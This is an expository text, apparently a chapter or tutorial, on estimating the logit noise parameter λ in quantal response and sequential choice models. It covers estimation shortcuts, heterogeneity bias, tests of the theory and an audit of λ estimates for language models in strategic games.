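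Most of the computing time goes into calculating expected payoffs. Every action has positive probability at finite λ, so a general-purpose program has to consider every combination of the players' actions. In 2016 *Doing statistical game theory* put the practical limit at about 100 strategies in total. Bland and Turocy are more optimistic about two-player games, where the derivatives need no extra payoff calculations. They traced the curve for a two-bidder auction with 50 types of bidder and 100 possible bids per type in about 20 minutes. For games with more players, they suggest writing code that exploits the structure of the game, or approximating the derivatives.

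### Fixing the values at the observed play

In a 2005 study of auctions, Patrick Bajari and Ali Hortaçsu introduced a shortcut. The observer computes each action's expected payoff against the other players' observed action frequencies, treats these payoffs as fixed, and fits λ with the ordinary logit rule. Because the payoffs no longer change with λ, the concavity proof applies again, and there is at most one maximum unless all the actions tie. If the players really are in a quantal response equilibrium, the observed frequencies approach the equilibrium probabilities as the data accumulate, so the estimated payoffs approach the true ones.

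Bland and Turocy compared the shortcut with the full equilibrium estimate. In one of their examples, a game from an experiment by Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura, the row player chose U 7.9% of the time and the column player chose L 69.0% of the time. The equilibrium estimate is λ̂ = 1.229, and the shortcut estimate is 1.074.

The two estimates of λ differ less than the behaviour they predict. Against the observed row players, L was worth only 0.13 more than R, so a λ near 1 gives L a probability of about 53%. In the fitted equilibrium, the row player chooses U only 3.8% of the time, which raises the advantage of L to 0.58 and its probability to 67%, much closer to the data. The shortcut's predicted probabilities also happen to form an equilibrium of the game, but at a λ of about 0.63.

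For Ochs's data the two methods give:

| Periods | U chosen | L chosen | Equilibrium λ̂ | Empirical-payoff λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 1.85 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | infinite | 0 |

In the last block, the equilibrium method describes the players as perfectly precise, while the method that holds action values fixed describes them as choosing at random. At the observed frequencies, U was worth 0.32 cents and D 0.20, yet the row players chose U less than half the time. L was worth 0.61 cents and R 0.51, yet the column players chose L only 28.5% of the time. Both groups therefore earned less than they would have by choosing at random against the same opponents, so the best non-negative λ for those fixed values is zero. The equilibrium method instead selects the point on the curve closest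 to the data, which is the Nash equilibrium.

The shortcut returned zero only because the row players chose U slightly less than half the time, which made L the better action. If they had chosen U 51% of the time and the column players had behaved as before, R would have been better and the shortcut would have returned 1.65.

More data would not fix this problem. At the Nash equilibrium, each player's two actions have the same expected payoff, so the empirical payoffs provide no information about λ, and which action looks better depends on chance. If Ochs's players followed the Nash equilibrium exactly, the shortcut would return zero in about half of all large samples, those in which U was played less than half the time, and a very large number in the rest.

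The first block shows a milder form of the problem. With the action values fixed at the observed play, estimating λ from the row players' choices alone gives 0.47, and from the column players' choices alone gives 9.1. The common estimate of 1.01 is close to the row players' estimate because their two actions differed more in value, which makes their choices more informative about λ.

The two methods agree exactly if the observed frequencies are a quantal response equilibrium. For the stag hunters who chose stag 90% of the time, the shortcut gives 3.66 without requiring knowledge of the branches. The methods also agree exactly if the difference in value between a player's actions doesn't depend on what the other players do, as in a public-goods game where each contribution costs and returns a constant amount. Otherwise, they agree approximately when the data lie close to the equilibrium curve,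 as in the two middle blocks.

Even when the model is correct, a finite sample never lands exactly on the curve. *Doing statistical game theory* simulated 100 data sets of 50 plays of Ochs's game with λ = 1.5. The equilibrium estimates averaged 1.50 and the shortcut's averaged 1.35, and the shortcut gave the lower estimate in 86 data sets. (The notebook then presents simulations of two other games as a check, but its code passes Ochs's game to the simulation again, so they add no evidence about other games.)

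The shortcut can overestimate the rationality parameter as well as underestimate it. Take a game in which choosing A rather than B gains a player 2 if the other player chooses A and loses 1 if the other chooses B. Suppose one player always chooses A and the other chooses A half the time. The equilibrium estimate is 0.88, and the shortcut gives 0.24. If choosing A instead gains 4 when the other player chooses B, the same data give an equilibrium estimate of 0.44 and a shortcut estimate of 0.54. Bland and Turocy prove that for symmetric games of this kind, the direction of the error depends on whether a player's incentive to choose A gets stronger or weaker as the other player chooses A more often.

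This matters most when an experimenter compares treatments. Bland and Turocy simulated two versions of a two-bidder auction that differed only in how much the bidders valued the prize, with a true λ of 16 in both. The shortcut's median estimates were 12.9 with low values and 15.0 with high values, compared with 16.1 and 16.2 for the equilibrium method. An experimenter using the shortcut could conclude that people bid more noisily when the prize is worth less to them. The bias can also affect estimates of other parameters. When the simulated bidders got an extra payoff of 1 from the pleasure of winning, the shortcut's median estimate of that payoff was 0.96 in the low-value auction at λ = 16, compared with 1.00 for the equilibrium method.

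Bland and Turocy conclude that in two-player games computing time is almost never a good reason to use the shortcut. Both had used it in earlier work, and Bland's tutorial *Application* revisits an experiment from that work, this time solving for the equilibrium. The shortcut is still useful for getting a quick starting value and for games too large to solve.

Another way to avoid the fixed point is to assume that each player makes a logit response to the other's last action, as *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) does. At any finite λ, play then settles into a unique long-run distribution, so there are no branches to choose between. The paper fits this distribution, which depends on λ in a complicated way. If the observer has recorded the order of play, it is simpler to model each choice given the opponent's previous action. The action values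 are then known before estimation, and the log-likelihood is concave in λ. However, assuming that players react to the last move instead of anticipating the next one changes the theory of how they behave.

### An agent that foresees its own errors

In a sequence of decisions, the noise can affect the action values even without an opponent. Scoring each action by its optimal long-run value, as in the chess studies that used tablebases, assumes that the agent expects to play perfectly from the next move on. These values are fixed, so the log-likelihood is concave in λ. If the agent instead expects to keep making mistakes, its action values depend on λ.

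Suppose the agent can take a sure 3, or go on to a second choice between 0 and 4. It makes both choices with the same λ. In the second choice it picks the 4 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−4λ)), so going on is worth

V(λ) = 4/(1 + exp(−4λ))

on average. This is 2 for an agent that chooses at random and approaches 4 for a precise one. In the first choice the agent goes on with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λ(V(λ) − 3))).

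The observer sees only the first choices, and the agent goes on in 70% of them. The log-likelihood per choice is then:

| λ | V(λ) | Probability of going on | Log-likelihood per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 50% | −0.693 |
| 0.13 | 2.51 | 48.4% | −0.706 |
| 0.27 | 3.00 | 50% | −0.693 |
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 56.5% | −0.649 |
| 0.93 | 3.91 | 69.9% | −0.611 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 88.1% | −0.726 |

For λ ≥ 0, the log-likelihood has two local maxima, one at λ = 0 and a higher one near λ = 0.93. When λ is below 0.27, the second choice is worth less than 3 because the agent would too often end up with 0. Raising λ slightly from 0 therefore makes the agent more likely to take the sure 3, which fits the data worse. Above 0.27, raising λ makes the agent more likely to go on, and the fit improves until the model's probability of going on reaches 70%.

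If the agent instead expects to choose perfectly later, going on is worth 4 whatever λ is, so the log-likelihood is concave and λ̂ = log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The two assumptions give similar estimates here because an agent with λ near 0.9 rarely gets the second choice wrong. If the agent went on in only 55% of cases, the estimate would be 0.20 for an agent that expects to choose perfectly and 0.45 for one that foresees its errors.

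For some data, the first choices don't identify λ. Suppose the agent goes on 48.5% of the time. An agent that foresees its errors would do this at both λ = 0.10 and λ = 0.16, so we could not tell these two values apart even with an unlimited number of first choices.

Observing the second choice solves both problems. Suppose the agent goes on in 70 of 100 first choices and then picks the option worth 4 in 68 of those 70. The options at the second choice have fixed values of 0 and 4, so these choices add a concave term to the log-likelihood. At λ = 0 this term has a slope of +132, compared with −20 from the first choices. The peak at zero disappears, leaving a single peak at about λ = 0.9. An observer should therefore record the later choices even if only the first one is of interest.

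The observer can tell which kind of agent it is by changing how much value a later mistake loses. If the second choice is between 3.9 and 4 instead of 0 and 4, an agent that expects to choose perfectly continues as often as before. An agent with a low λ that foresees its errors continues more often, because a mistake now loses only 0.1.

### What other sequential models assume

The two-stage example is a one-player case of agent quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey (1998) defined in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* for games in which players move in turn. They treat each decision point as a separate agent that responds noisily and expects noise at all later points, including those where the same player moves.

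They applied it to the centipede game, in which two players alternate, each either taking the larger share of a growing pot or passing it on. In the version that Goeree and colleagues describe, the first player can take 4 dollars and leave 1, but if she passes, the second player can take 8 and leave her 2. Perfectly rational players would reason back from the last move and take at once, yet fewer than 10% do so in the laboratory. Some researchers had explained this by altruism. In the 1998 model, selfish players pass too, because the other player may pass in turn, even if only by mistake.

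If everyone sees all the earlier moves and the game must end, the observer can compute the values by working back from the last decision. Each λ then gives one set of probabilities, so there are no separate branches. The log-likelihood can still have several peaks, as the example shows. The observer must again solve for a fixed point when players move simultaneously or the game has no last stage. *EvoQRE* (Pham, Tran and colleagues, 2026) defines the equilibrium for continuing games such as traffic, where the value of a driver's action includes everything that follows when all drivers, including this one, keep choosing noisily.

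Economists more often use the model that John Rust published in 1987, in a study of when a bus company's maintenance superintendent replaced engines. It is a random utility model, so the agent knows it will again be able to act on influences that the observer does not see, and this makes future choices more valuable. With errors shifted to average zero, a future choice among actions worth Q(b) is worth

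(1/λ) log Σ exp(λQ(b)).

At λ = 0.13 the second choice between 0 and 4 is worth 7.59 to Rust's agent, but only 2.51 to an agent that regards its noise as mistakes. Maximum causal entropy models, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed around 2010 to infer rewards from demonstrations, use the same formula as Rust's agent. It follows from choosing the most random behaviour consistent with the observed averages. *EvoQRE* equates an agent that uses this formula with one that makes a logit response to expected payoffs. That is right for a single decision, but in a sequence the two coincide only if every action leads to equally random behaviour later.

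When each action's outcome is certain, Rust's formula amounts to an ordinary logit choice among complete paths with known values. In the example, the three paths are worth 3, 0 and 4, so their probabilities are proportional to exp(3λ), 1 and exp(4λ). The log-likelihood of fully observed paths is therefore concave in λ. If the payoffs are weighted sums of attributes with unknown weights w, the log-likelihood is concave in the products θ = λw but, as with a single decision, not jointly in λ and w. It also need not be concave in other parameters, such as the agent's discount rate.

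Here too, the log-likelihood can fail to be concave when part of the path is hidden. If the observer sees only that the agent went on 70% of the time, the log-likelihood per choice starts at −0.613 at λ = 0, dips to −0.620 near λ = 0.27 and peaks at −0.611 near λ = 0.81. It starts close to its peak because two of the three paths go on, so even an agent choosing at random goes on two thirds of the time, which is close to the observed 70%.

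Chance events cause trouble in another way. Suppose an action leads to different situations with known probabilities. The agent's choice depends on the average value of those situations, while the record contains the one that actually occurred. The log-likelihood then contains the difference between the two for every step. These differences average out in the long run, but in a finite record they can bend the curve upwards. Maximum causal entropy estimation usually avoids them by maximising

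θ·f̄ − V(θ),

where f̄ lists the average total of each attribute along the observed paths and V(θ) is the value of the starting situation by Rust's formula, with λ absorbed into θ. V is convex, because averaging convex functions and taking the logarithm of a sum of their exponentials both preserve convexity. The objective is therefore concave in θ whether or not chance plays a part. Without chance events it equals the average log-likelihood per path.

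| Model | What a later choice is worth | Concavity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed optimal values | its best outcome | in λ |
| Agent quantal response equilibrium | its average outcome at λ | not guaranteed |
| Rust, complete paths without chance | the log-sum formula | in θ = λw, and in λ if w is known |
| Rust, with chance events | the log-sum formula | not guaranteed in a finite record |
| Maximum causal entropy objective | the log-sum formula | in θ = λw |

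The first row requires known payoffs. If the weights are unknown, the optimal plan changes with them, so the optimal values are no longer linear in the weights.

In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller introduced a sequential version of the empirical-payoff shortcut for models like Rust's. The observer estimates later behaviour directly from the data and uses it to value the earlier actions. In the example, there are 68 successes in 70 second choices, so the estimated value of going on is 3.89. With this value fixed, the log-likelihood of the first choices is concave and λ̂ = 0.96. The method works well here because the second choices are very one-sided. With only a few of them, the error in the 3.89 would carry over into λ̂.

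### Finding the highest peak

When concavity is not guaranteed, the observer should look at the whole curve before trusting any single search. With one parameter this is cheap.

1. Compute the log-likelihood at λ = 0 and at a hundred or so values spaced evenly in log λ, from a λ at which choices are almost random to one at which they are almost always the best available.
2. Add the limit of infinite λ. In a game this means the Nash equilibria that the branches approach.
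3. Plot the results, and run a local search from every point that is higher than both its neighbours. Count the two ends as candidates as well.
4. Keep the highest peak, and report any other that comes close.

In a game, the horizontal axis should be the distance along the branch, with one plot per branch. Gambit sets the steps along the branch automatically, so the observer cannot fix the λ values of the traced points in advance, though a separate function solves for the equilibrium at chosen values. If there are unknowns besides λ, the observer can maximise over them at each grid value, using several starting points. Starting every search at or near λ = 0 is risky because in both Ochs's last block and the two-stage example, the log-likelihood falls as λ rises from zero, so the search would stop at zero.

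The plot also shows uncertainty that a standard error can miss, since a standard error describes only the curvature at one peak. Suppose the agent in the two-stage example goes on in 16 of 23 first choices. The values of λ whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum then form two separate ranges, from 0 to 0.03 and from 0.24 to 1.79. A program that searches outwards from the peak for the ends of the interval would report only the second range, even though random choice (λ = 0) is also compatible with the data.

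## Judging whether one noise parameter describes the agent

Maximum likelihood returns a λ for any record of choices, whatever produced them. Suppose an agent always takes the first of two listed actions, regardless of their values. If the better action is always worth one point more and comes first in 700 of 1,000 decisions, the estimate is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 per point, with a standard error of 0.07. The estimate looks precise and the log-likelihood is strictly concave, but the concavity comes from the formula for the choice probabilities, so it holds whether or not the agent follows that formula.

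The estimate can still be interpreted as the λ of a logit agent that would on average have earned as much as this agent in the same decisions. But it can mislead an observer who uses it to predict other decisions. If the experimenter reversed the list, this agent would take the better action only 300 times, and the best-fitting non-negative λ would be 0.

### Values the agent does not share

An agent that consistently pursues something the observer left out usually looks noisy. Suppose a commuter with λ = 4 per dollar cares about both fares and travel time, but the observer counts only fares. In every decision, the fares differ by one dollar, and the commuter also values the difference in travel time at one dollar. If the cheaper route is faster in half of the decisions, the commuter takes the cheaper route 75% of the time overall, and the observer estimates λ at 1.10 per dollar.

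Omitted reasons inflate λ̂ when they reinforce the observer's values and lower it when they are unrelated or opposed. If the cheaper route is always the faster one, the true gap is two dollars but the observer sees only one, so the estimate is 8. If the cheaper route is always slower, the differences in price and time cancel and the estimate is 0.

Noise should not make the agent choose one kind of action more often than another of equal value. If the commuter's apparent mistakes are mostly fast routes, the observer can add travel time as a second attribute and test whether its weight is zero. The bonus for the least guarded gate in the security games was such an attribute.

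### One λ for a mixed population

Suppose the members of a group choose between two actions whose values differ by one point, half of them with λ = 0 and half with λ = 4. The first half take the better action 50% of the time and the second half 98%. Together they take it 74% of the time, so the pooled estimate of λ is 1.05, although the group's average λ is 2.

The reason is that extra precision changes a noisy agent's behaviour more than a precise agent's. Raising λ from 0 to 2 increases the share of good choices from 50% to 88%, while raising it from 2 to 4 adds only another 10 points. Golman (2011), in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*, proves that with two actions the pooled λ is always below the average of the individual ones, for logit noise and for any other noise with a single-peaked distribution. With logit noise, the pooled value approaches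 the true average when the gap is tiny and the lowest λ in the group when the gap is huge. For the half-and-half group:

| Gap between the actions (points) | Better action taken | Pooled λ̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54.9% | 1.98 |
| 0.5 | 69.0% | 1.60 |
| 1 | 74.1% | 1.05 |
| 2 | 75.0% | 0.55 |
| 5 | 75.0% | 0.22 |

A pooled λ can therefore predict badly when the stakes change. Golman uses an experiment in which 214 people chose between an action A and an action B that always paid one point less. They took A 90% of the time, which gives λ̂ = log 9 ≈ 2.2. The same 90% would result if half of them had λ = 1.39 and the other half chose almost perfectly, with λ = 461. If the experimenter divided all payoffs by 100, the pooled estimate would predict that people take A 50.5% of the time, but this mixed group would take it 75% of the time. Fitting a single λ to the mixed group's choices at the lower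 payoffs would give about 108.

Golman also simulated 8,013 games that could have more than two actions. The pooled λ was below the average λ in 93% of them, and overall it was 85% of the average. In further runs with fixed payoffs, it was always below. But the pooled λ can also exceed the average. If one action is worth 1 and nine are worth 0, agents with λ = 0 take the good action 10% of the time, and agents with λ = 2 take it 45% of the time. Pooling equal numbers of each gives an estimate of 1.23, although their average λ is 1. This happens because, with so many bad actions, each increase in λ at first raises the share of good choices by more than the last.

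Fitting each person separately avoids the problem if everyone made enough choices. Twice the gain in log-likelihood over a single shared λ then gives a test of whether people differ in λ, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of people minus one. When each person made only a few choices, a hierarchical model is safer.

### Noise that changes

A single agent whose λ changes can produce the same record as a mixed population. Suppose an agent gets 25 of its first 50 decisions right and 49 of the next 50, always with a gap of one point. The pooled estimate is again 1.05, which predicts that 74% of later decisions will be right, while the second block alone gives 3.9 and predicts 98%. Fitting the two blocks separately raises the log-likelihood from −57.3 to −39.6. Twice the gain is 35.5, above the 5% cutoff of 3.84.

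The agent may have had λ ≈ 4 all along and improved only because it learned which action was better. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, stress that a logit rule with a fixed λ is not itself a model of learning. They combine the rule with value estimates that approach the truth over time, and show that an observer who knows λ can then recover the rewards, up to an added constant, from how often the agent takes each action. If the observer knows only that the agent's average shortfall against the best action shrinks to zero, the choices can reveal which action is best but not by how much. An observer who already knows the values and wants to estimate λ has an easier task, and can discard the early decisions or model what the agent believed at the time.

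A single λ may also fail to describe choices at different stakes. The logit rule implies that multiplying all payoffs by 100 makes choices far more accurate, but people may make larger errors when the sums are larger. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, observe that an error of 25 cents is unlikely in a decision about pennies and common in one about hundreds of dollars. They cite an experiment by Susan Laury and Charles Holt in which choices became no less variable as payoffs rose from several dollars to several hundred. A power rule, with probabilities proportional to payoff^λ, fitted those data better. Under that rule with λ = 1, a person takes 2 dollars over 1 dollar 67% of the time, and 200 dollars over 100 dollars equally often. The logit rule with λ = 1 per dollar gives 73% and almost 100%. The power rule is the logit rule with the logarithm of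 the payoff as the value, so its log-likelihood is still concave.

The evidence from games is mixed. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, cite one study in which a single noise level explained how behaviour changed across treatments. They also cite a formal test on auction data that rejected a constant noise level, and a comparison across games in which a single level did poorly. In other experiments the best-fitting noise level changed as players gained experience. Most researchers had estimated a new λ for each treatment, which hides any failure of a single λ to fit them all.

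*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes making λ a function of the situation, so that a person can be precise in familiar situations and erratic in difficult ones. With data from only one person, an observer cannot distinguish a change in λ from a change in the person's goals. Lerner therefore assumes that several people share goals but differ in which situations they handle precisely. Lerner did not run the planned tests on human data, so how much the method helps in practice is unknown.

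### Agents who benefit from a wrong estimate

An attacker who knows that a defender is estimating λ may choose badly on purpose to distort the estimate. *The risk of attacker behavioral learning* and *A complete analysis on the risk of using quantal response*, which both cite Yang and colleagues, are about this danger.

One guard protects two gates. An attacker earns 4 points at one gate and 2 at the other if the gate is unguarded, and nothing if it is guarded. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. During a trial period the guard spends half the time at each gate, so an attack earns 2 points on average at the 4-point gate and 1 at the 2-point gate. A precise attacker would always choose the 4-point gate. An attacker that chooses both equally often earns half a point less per round on average, and the defender estimates its λ at 0.

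Against random attacks, the defender does best by always guarding the richer gate. The attacker can then collect 2 points every round at the other one. If the attacker had shown its true precision, the defender would have guarded the richer gate two thirds of the time, and the attacker would have averaged 1.33 points per round at either gate. By deceiving the defender, the attacker therefore gains 0.67 points in each later round, and it scores more overall if the later phase is more than three quarters as long as the trial.

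No test on the trial data can distinguish this attacker from an agent with λ = 0, because it chooses exactly as such an agent would. The defender can protect itself by ignoring the estimate and guarding the richer gate two thirds of the time, which limits its average loss to 1.33 points per round whatever the attacker does. If the attacker really is random, the defender loses a third of a point more per round than it would by trusting the estimate. When people want to appear skilled, the estimate may instead be too high, because they may take more care while someone is watching.

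### Checking the fit

The simplest check is to group decisions by value gap and compare how often the agent took the better action with what the model predicts. Consider an agent that takes the worse of two actions 20% of the time, however large the gap. The observer has 100 decisions at each of four gaps, and the estimate from all 400 is λ̂ = 0.54:

| Gap (points) | Better action taken | Predicted at λ̂ = 0.54 | λ̂ from this gap alone |
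|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 57% | 2.77 |
| 1 | 80% | 63% | 1.39 |
| 2 | 80% | 75% | 0.69 |
| 4 | 80% | 90% | 0.35 |

The model predicts too many mistakes at small gaps and too few at the largest. A chi-squared statistic for the mismatch is 46, above the 5% cutoff of 7.8 for three degrees of freedom. Fitting a separate λ at each gap raises the log-likelihood by 23.6, and doubling that gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 47, nearly the same as the chi-squared statistic.

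A likelihood-ratio test against λ = 0 would have missed the problem, because it tests whether the agent does better than chance, not whether its errors follow the logit rule. The log-likelihood is −223.8 at the estimate and −277.3 for random choice, so the statistic is 107. This is far above the 5% cutoff of 3.84, so the agent clearly does better than chance. (If λ cannot be negative, the cutoff is 2.71, because in large samples half of all random choosers have an estimate of exactly zero.)

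Predicting held-out decisions is a harder test, especially when they differ from the ones used for the estimate. Fitting λ to the two smaller gaps gives an estimate of 1.72, which implies one mistake in a thousand decisions at a gap of 4, but the agent makes 20 in a hundred. The log-likelihood of those hundred decisions is −138, far worse than the −69 from assuming that the agent chooses at random with equal probability. A random split of all 400 decisions would have been a much easier test, because both halves would contain the same mix of gaps.

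The observer should also fit another one-parameter model for comparison. A fixed error rate of 20% has a log-likelihood of −200.2, which is 23.6 higher than that of the logit rule. If the agent is usually sensitive to value but occasionally slips, the observer can combine the two models by assuming that the agent chooses at random with a small probability and otherwise follows the logit rule. The log-likelihood is then no longer concave in λ, because the probability of a bad choice never falls below the probability of making it by a random slip. The observer therefore has to search the whole curve for the maximum.

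λ̂ can fall at larger gaps because of a fixed error rate, a mixed population like the one in the earlier table, or noise that grows with the stakes. Repeating the comparison for each person distinguishes a mixed population from the other two. Multiplying all payoffs by the same factor can help tell those two apart, because behaviour stays the same under a fixed error rate but changes under most other forms of noise (the power rule is an exception).

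Some designs allow no such check. If every decision offers the same two actions with the same gap, the logit rule can exactly reproduce any share of good choices from 50% upwards. With three actions, the rule can fail to match the observed shares. The earlier agent earned 16 points in ten decisions by taking the best action eight times and the worst twice. If it kept up those proportions for 100 decisions, the model would predict 24 choices of the middle action, but the agent would have made none.

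### Can any behaviour contradict the model?

Researchers had often cited the close fit of quantal response equilibrium to experimental data as evidence for the model. Haile and colleagues showed that a close fit is little evidence for the model unless one restricts the distribution of errors. Otherwise, the model can reproduce any action frequencies in any single game, as long as every action has positive probability.

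The proof takes the observed frequencies as given. These determine the expected payoff of every action, so each player chooses among actions with known expected payoffs. The next step is to find, for each player, errors that average zero and produce that player's observed frequencies. Each player is then responding to what the others actually do, so the frequencies form an equilibrium.

Goeree and colleagues give a simple version of the last step that also applies to an agent with no opponent. Suppose a person chooses an action worth 1 over an action worth 2 90% of the time. Let the error on the better action always be zero, and let the error on the worse one be +2 with probability 90% and −18 with probability 10%. The errors average zero, and the person always chooses the action with the highest value plus error.

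Requiring both errors to have the same distribution does not help if they can be correlated. Let the better action's error be uniform between −10 and 10. Let the worse action's error be the same number plus 2, except that anything above 10 wraps round to the bottom of the range. Both errors are now uniform, but the worse action's error is larger by 2 in 90% of cases, so the person again chooses the worse action 90% of the time.

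Haile and colleagues argued that a test of the theory needs further assumptions and is only as informative as those assumptions are restrictive. They did not conclude that the theory was wrong. A later model of noisy play also needs further assumptions to be testable. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) proves that its equilibrium can explain any such behaviour unless one limits the beliefs players may hold about their payoffs.

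Most applications restrict the errors by assuming the logit form. For given payoffs, every logit prediction lies on a curve with one parameter, so data from a game with several actions can easily contradict the model. But Haile and colleagues warn that the restriction can be weaker than it looks. In one three-action game that McKelvey and Palfrey analysed, players should almost never take one action, and the logit equilibria allow nearly any division between the other two, provided a particular one of them is at least as common as the other. Haile and colleagues recommend plotting all the outcomes a model allows before taking a good fit as support for it.

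Goeree and colleagues replied with conditions weaker than the logit form. A regular quantal response gives every action a positive probability, varies smoothly with payoffs, makes an action more likely when its own payoff rises, and makes better actions more likely than worse ones. The last condition rules out both constructions above.

In their example game, the row player wins a point if the choices match and loses one otherwise, with the reverse for the column player, except that the row player wins 9 when the outcome is Up and Left. The conditions allow only pairs of choice probabilities in which Up has a probability of at least one half and Left a probability between one sixth and one half. These make up 16.7% of all possible pairs. The conditions also imply that raising the 9 makes the row player choose Up more often, as people do in the laboratory.

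Even the condition that better actions are more likely is an assumption about the errors. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3, with normal errors of variance 10, 0.01 and 0.01. The agent then picks the worst action about 26% of the time, because that action's error is occasionally very large, and almost never picks the middle one. The paper's figure of about one half for the worst action is too high for these variances. Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that people behave this way. *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, by Goeree, Holt and other colleagues, later addressed the same objections with a nonparametric version that predicts a set of outcomes instead of a single point.

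Comparing choices across several games gives tests that do not depend on the logit form. Haile and colleagues show that if the errors have the same distribution in each game, an action cannot become less common when its expected payoff rises and the other actions' payoffs stay the same. Another test removes some of the actions. If the expected payoffs of the remaining actions stay the same, none of them should become less common, even if the errors are larger for some actions than for others. An observer of a single agent can use both tests because neither requires an opponent.

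### What the experiments rejected

*Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) tested quantal response equilibrium across several matching-pennies games without assuming a particular form for the errors. It rejected the equilibrium in the pooled data, but could not reject quantal response behaviour for more than half of the subjects. An earlier version of the study notes that a rejection could also mean that players were averse to risk, that their errors changed from game to game, or that different groups were playing different equilibria.

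Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, removed one of those explanations by also treating each person's utility for money as unknown. They strongly rejected the logit rule in a matching-pennies experiment. Compared with a logistic distribution, the estimated errors were more often very small or extremely large and less often moderate. People also tended to choose whichever action appeared at the top of the screen.

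The test rejected quantal response for about 70% of participants under the usual assumptions about utility and errors, and for 30% when both were flexible. In simulations where players followed a quantal response equilibrium, wrong assumptions about utility or errors could make a nominal 5% test reject more than 90% of the time, so many of the original rejections may have been mistaken. The flexible test still rejected quantal response almost every time when the simulated players followed a different theory. A failed logit fit is therefore weak evidence that someone ignores payoffs, because the person may respond to them with a different kind of noise.

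### Fitted λ for language models

Several of these failures occur together in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, in which Mateo Pechon-Elkins and Jon Chun corrected their own earlier benchmark. In one game, two language models each draw a number from 1 to 6, claim that number or a higher one, and decide which of the other's claims to challenge. The higher claim earns 3 points and a tie earns 1. A challenged player loses 4 points for a bluff and gains 2 for an honest claim.

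The λ estimates use a payoff equal to the claimed number, plus 2 for an unchallenged bluff, but the game never awarded either amount. This difference can reverse which action is better. Suppose a player draws a 2, and the opponent challenges 40% of claims and is equally likely to claim any number. Under the payoff used for the estimates, claiming 6 is worth 3.2 and the honest claim is worth 2.24. In the game as played, claiming 6 is worth 1.07 and the honest claim is worth 1.47. The estimate would therefore treat a model's correct choice of the honest claim as a mistake.

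With that formula, the five language models with usable data had estimates from 0.53 for Claude Haiku to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. Their confidence intervals were fairly narrow, but these account only for chance variation in the choices, not for errors in the values. A rival model that gave each language model a fixed bluffing rate predicted held-out choices at least as well as every quantal response model tested.

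The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows that λ̂ can be precisely estimated at 0 even when an agent is not choosing at random. Among valid responses, the language models cooperated in 89% to 95% of rounds, depending on the stage of the game, while a random player would cooperate in half. Yet λ̂ was 0 for all six models with usable data, with upper bounds of 0.002 or less. Defecting gains 1 to 2 points in the current round, and the payoff formula gave limited weight to future cooperation, so by that formula the models earned less than random choice would have. However, the models did not know when the game would end, and steady cooperation can be rational in such a game.

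The seventh model, Kimi K2, had an estimate of 1.10 in the first version of the study. In 78% of its rounds, it used up its output limit on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the software recorded as a defection. The estimate therefore mainly reflected the software's default.

GPT-4o-mini's play also depended on how the game was worded. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the bluffing game in more formal or minimal terms, its rate of bluffing on low numbers rose from 8% to between 65% and 67%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%. Any λ estimated for GPT-4o-mini would therefore apply only to one description of the game.

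The fitted λ is also ambiguous because it depends on sampling temperature. In a small experiment with Claude Haiku at four temperatures, bluffing rates were between 50% and 65% with no clear trend, but ten games at each temperature were too few to determine how large the effect is. In the audit, the λ values serve as summaries that depend on the payoff formula and the model, and they are not compared with estimates for people.
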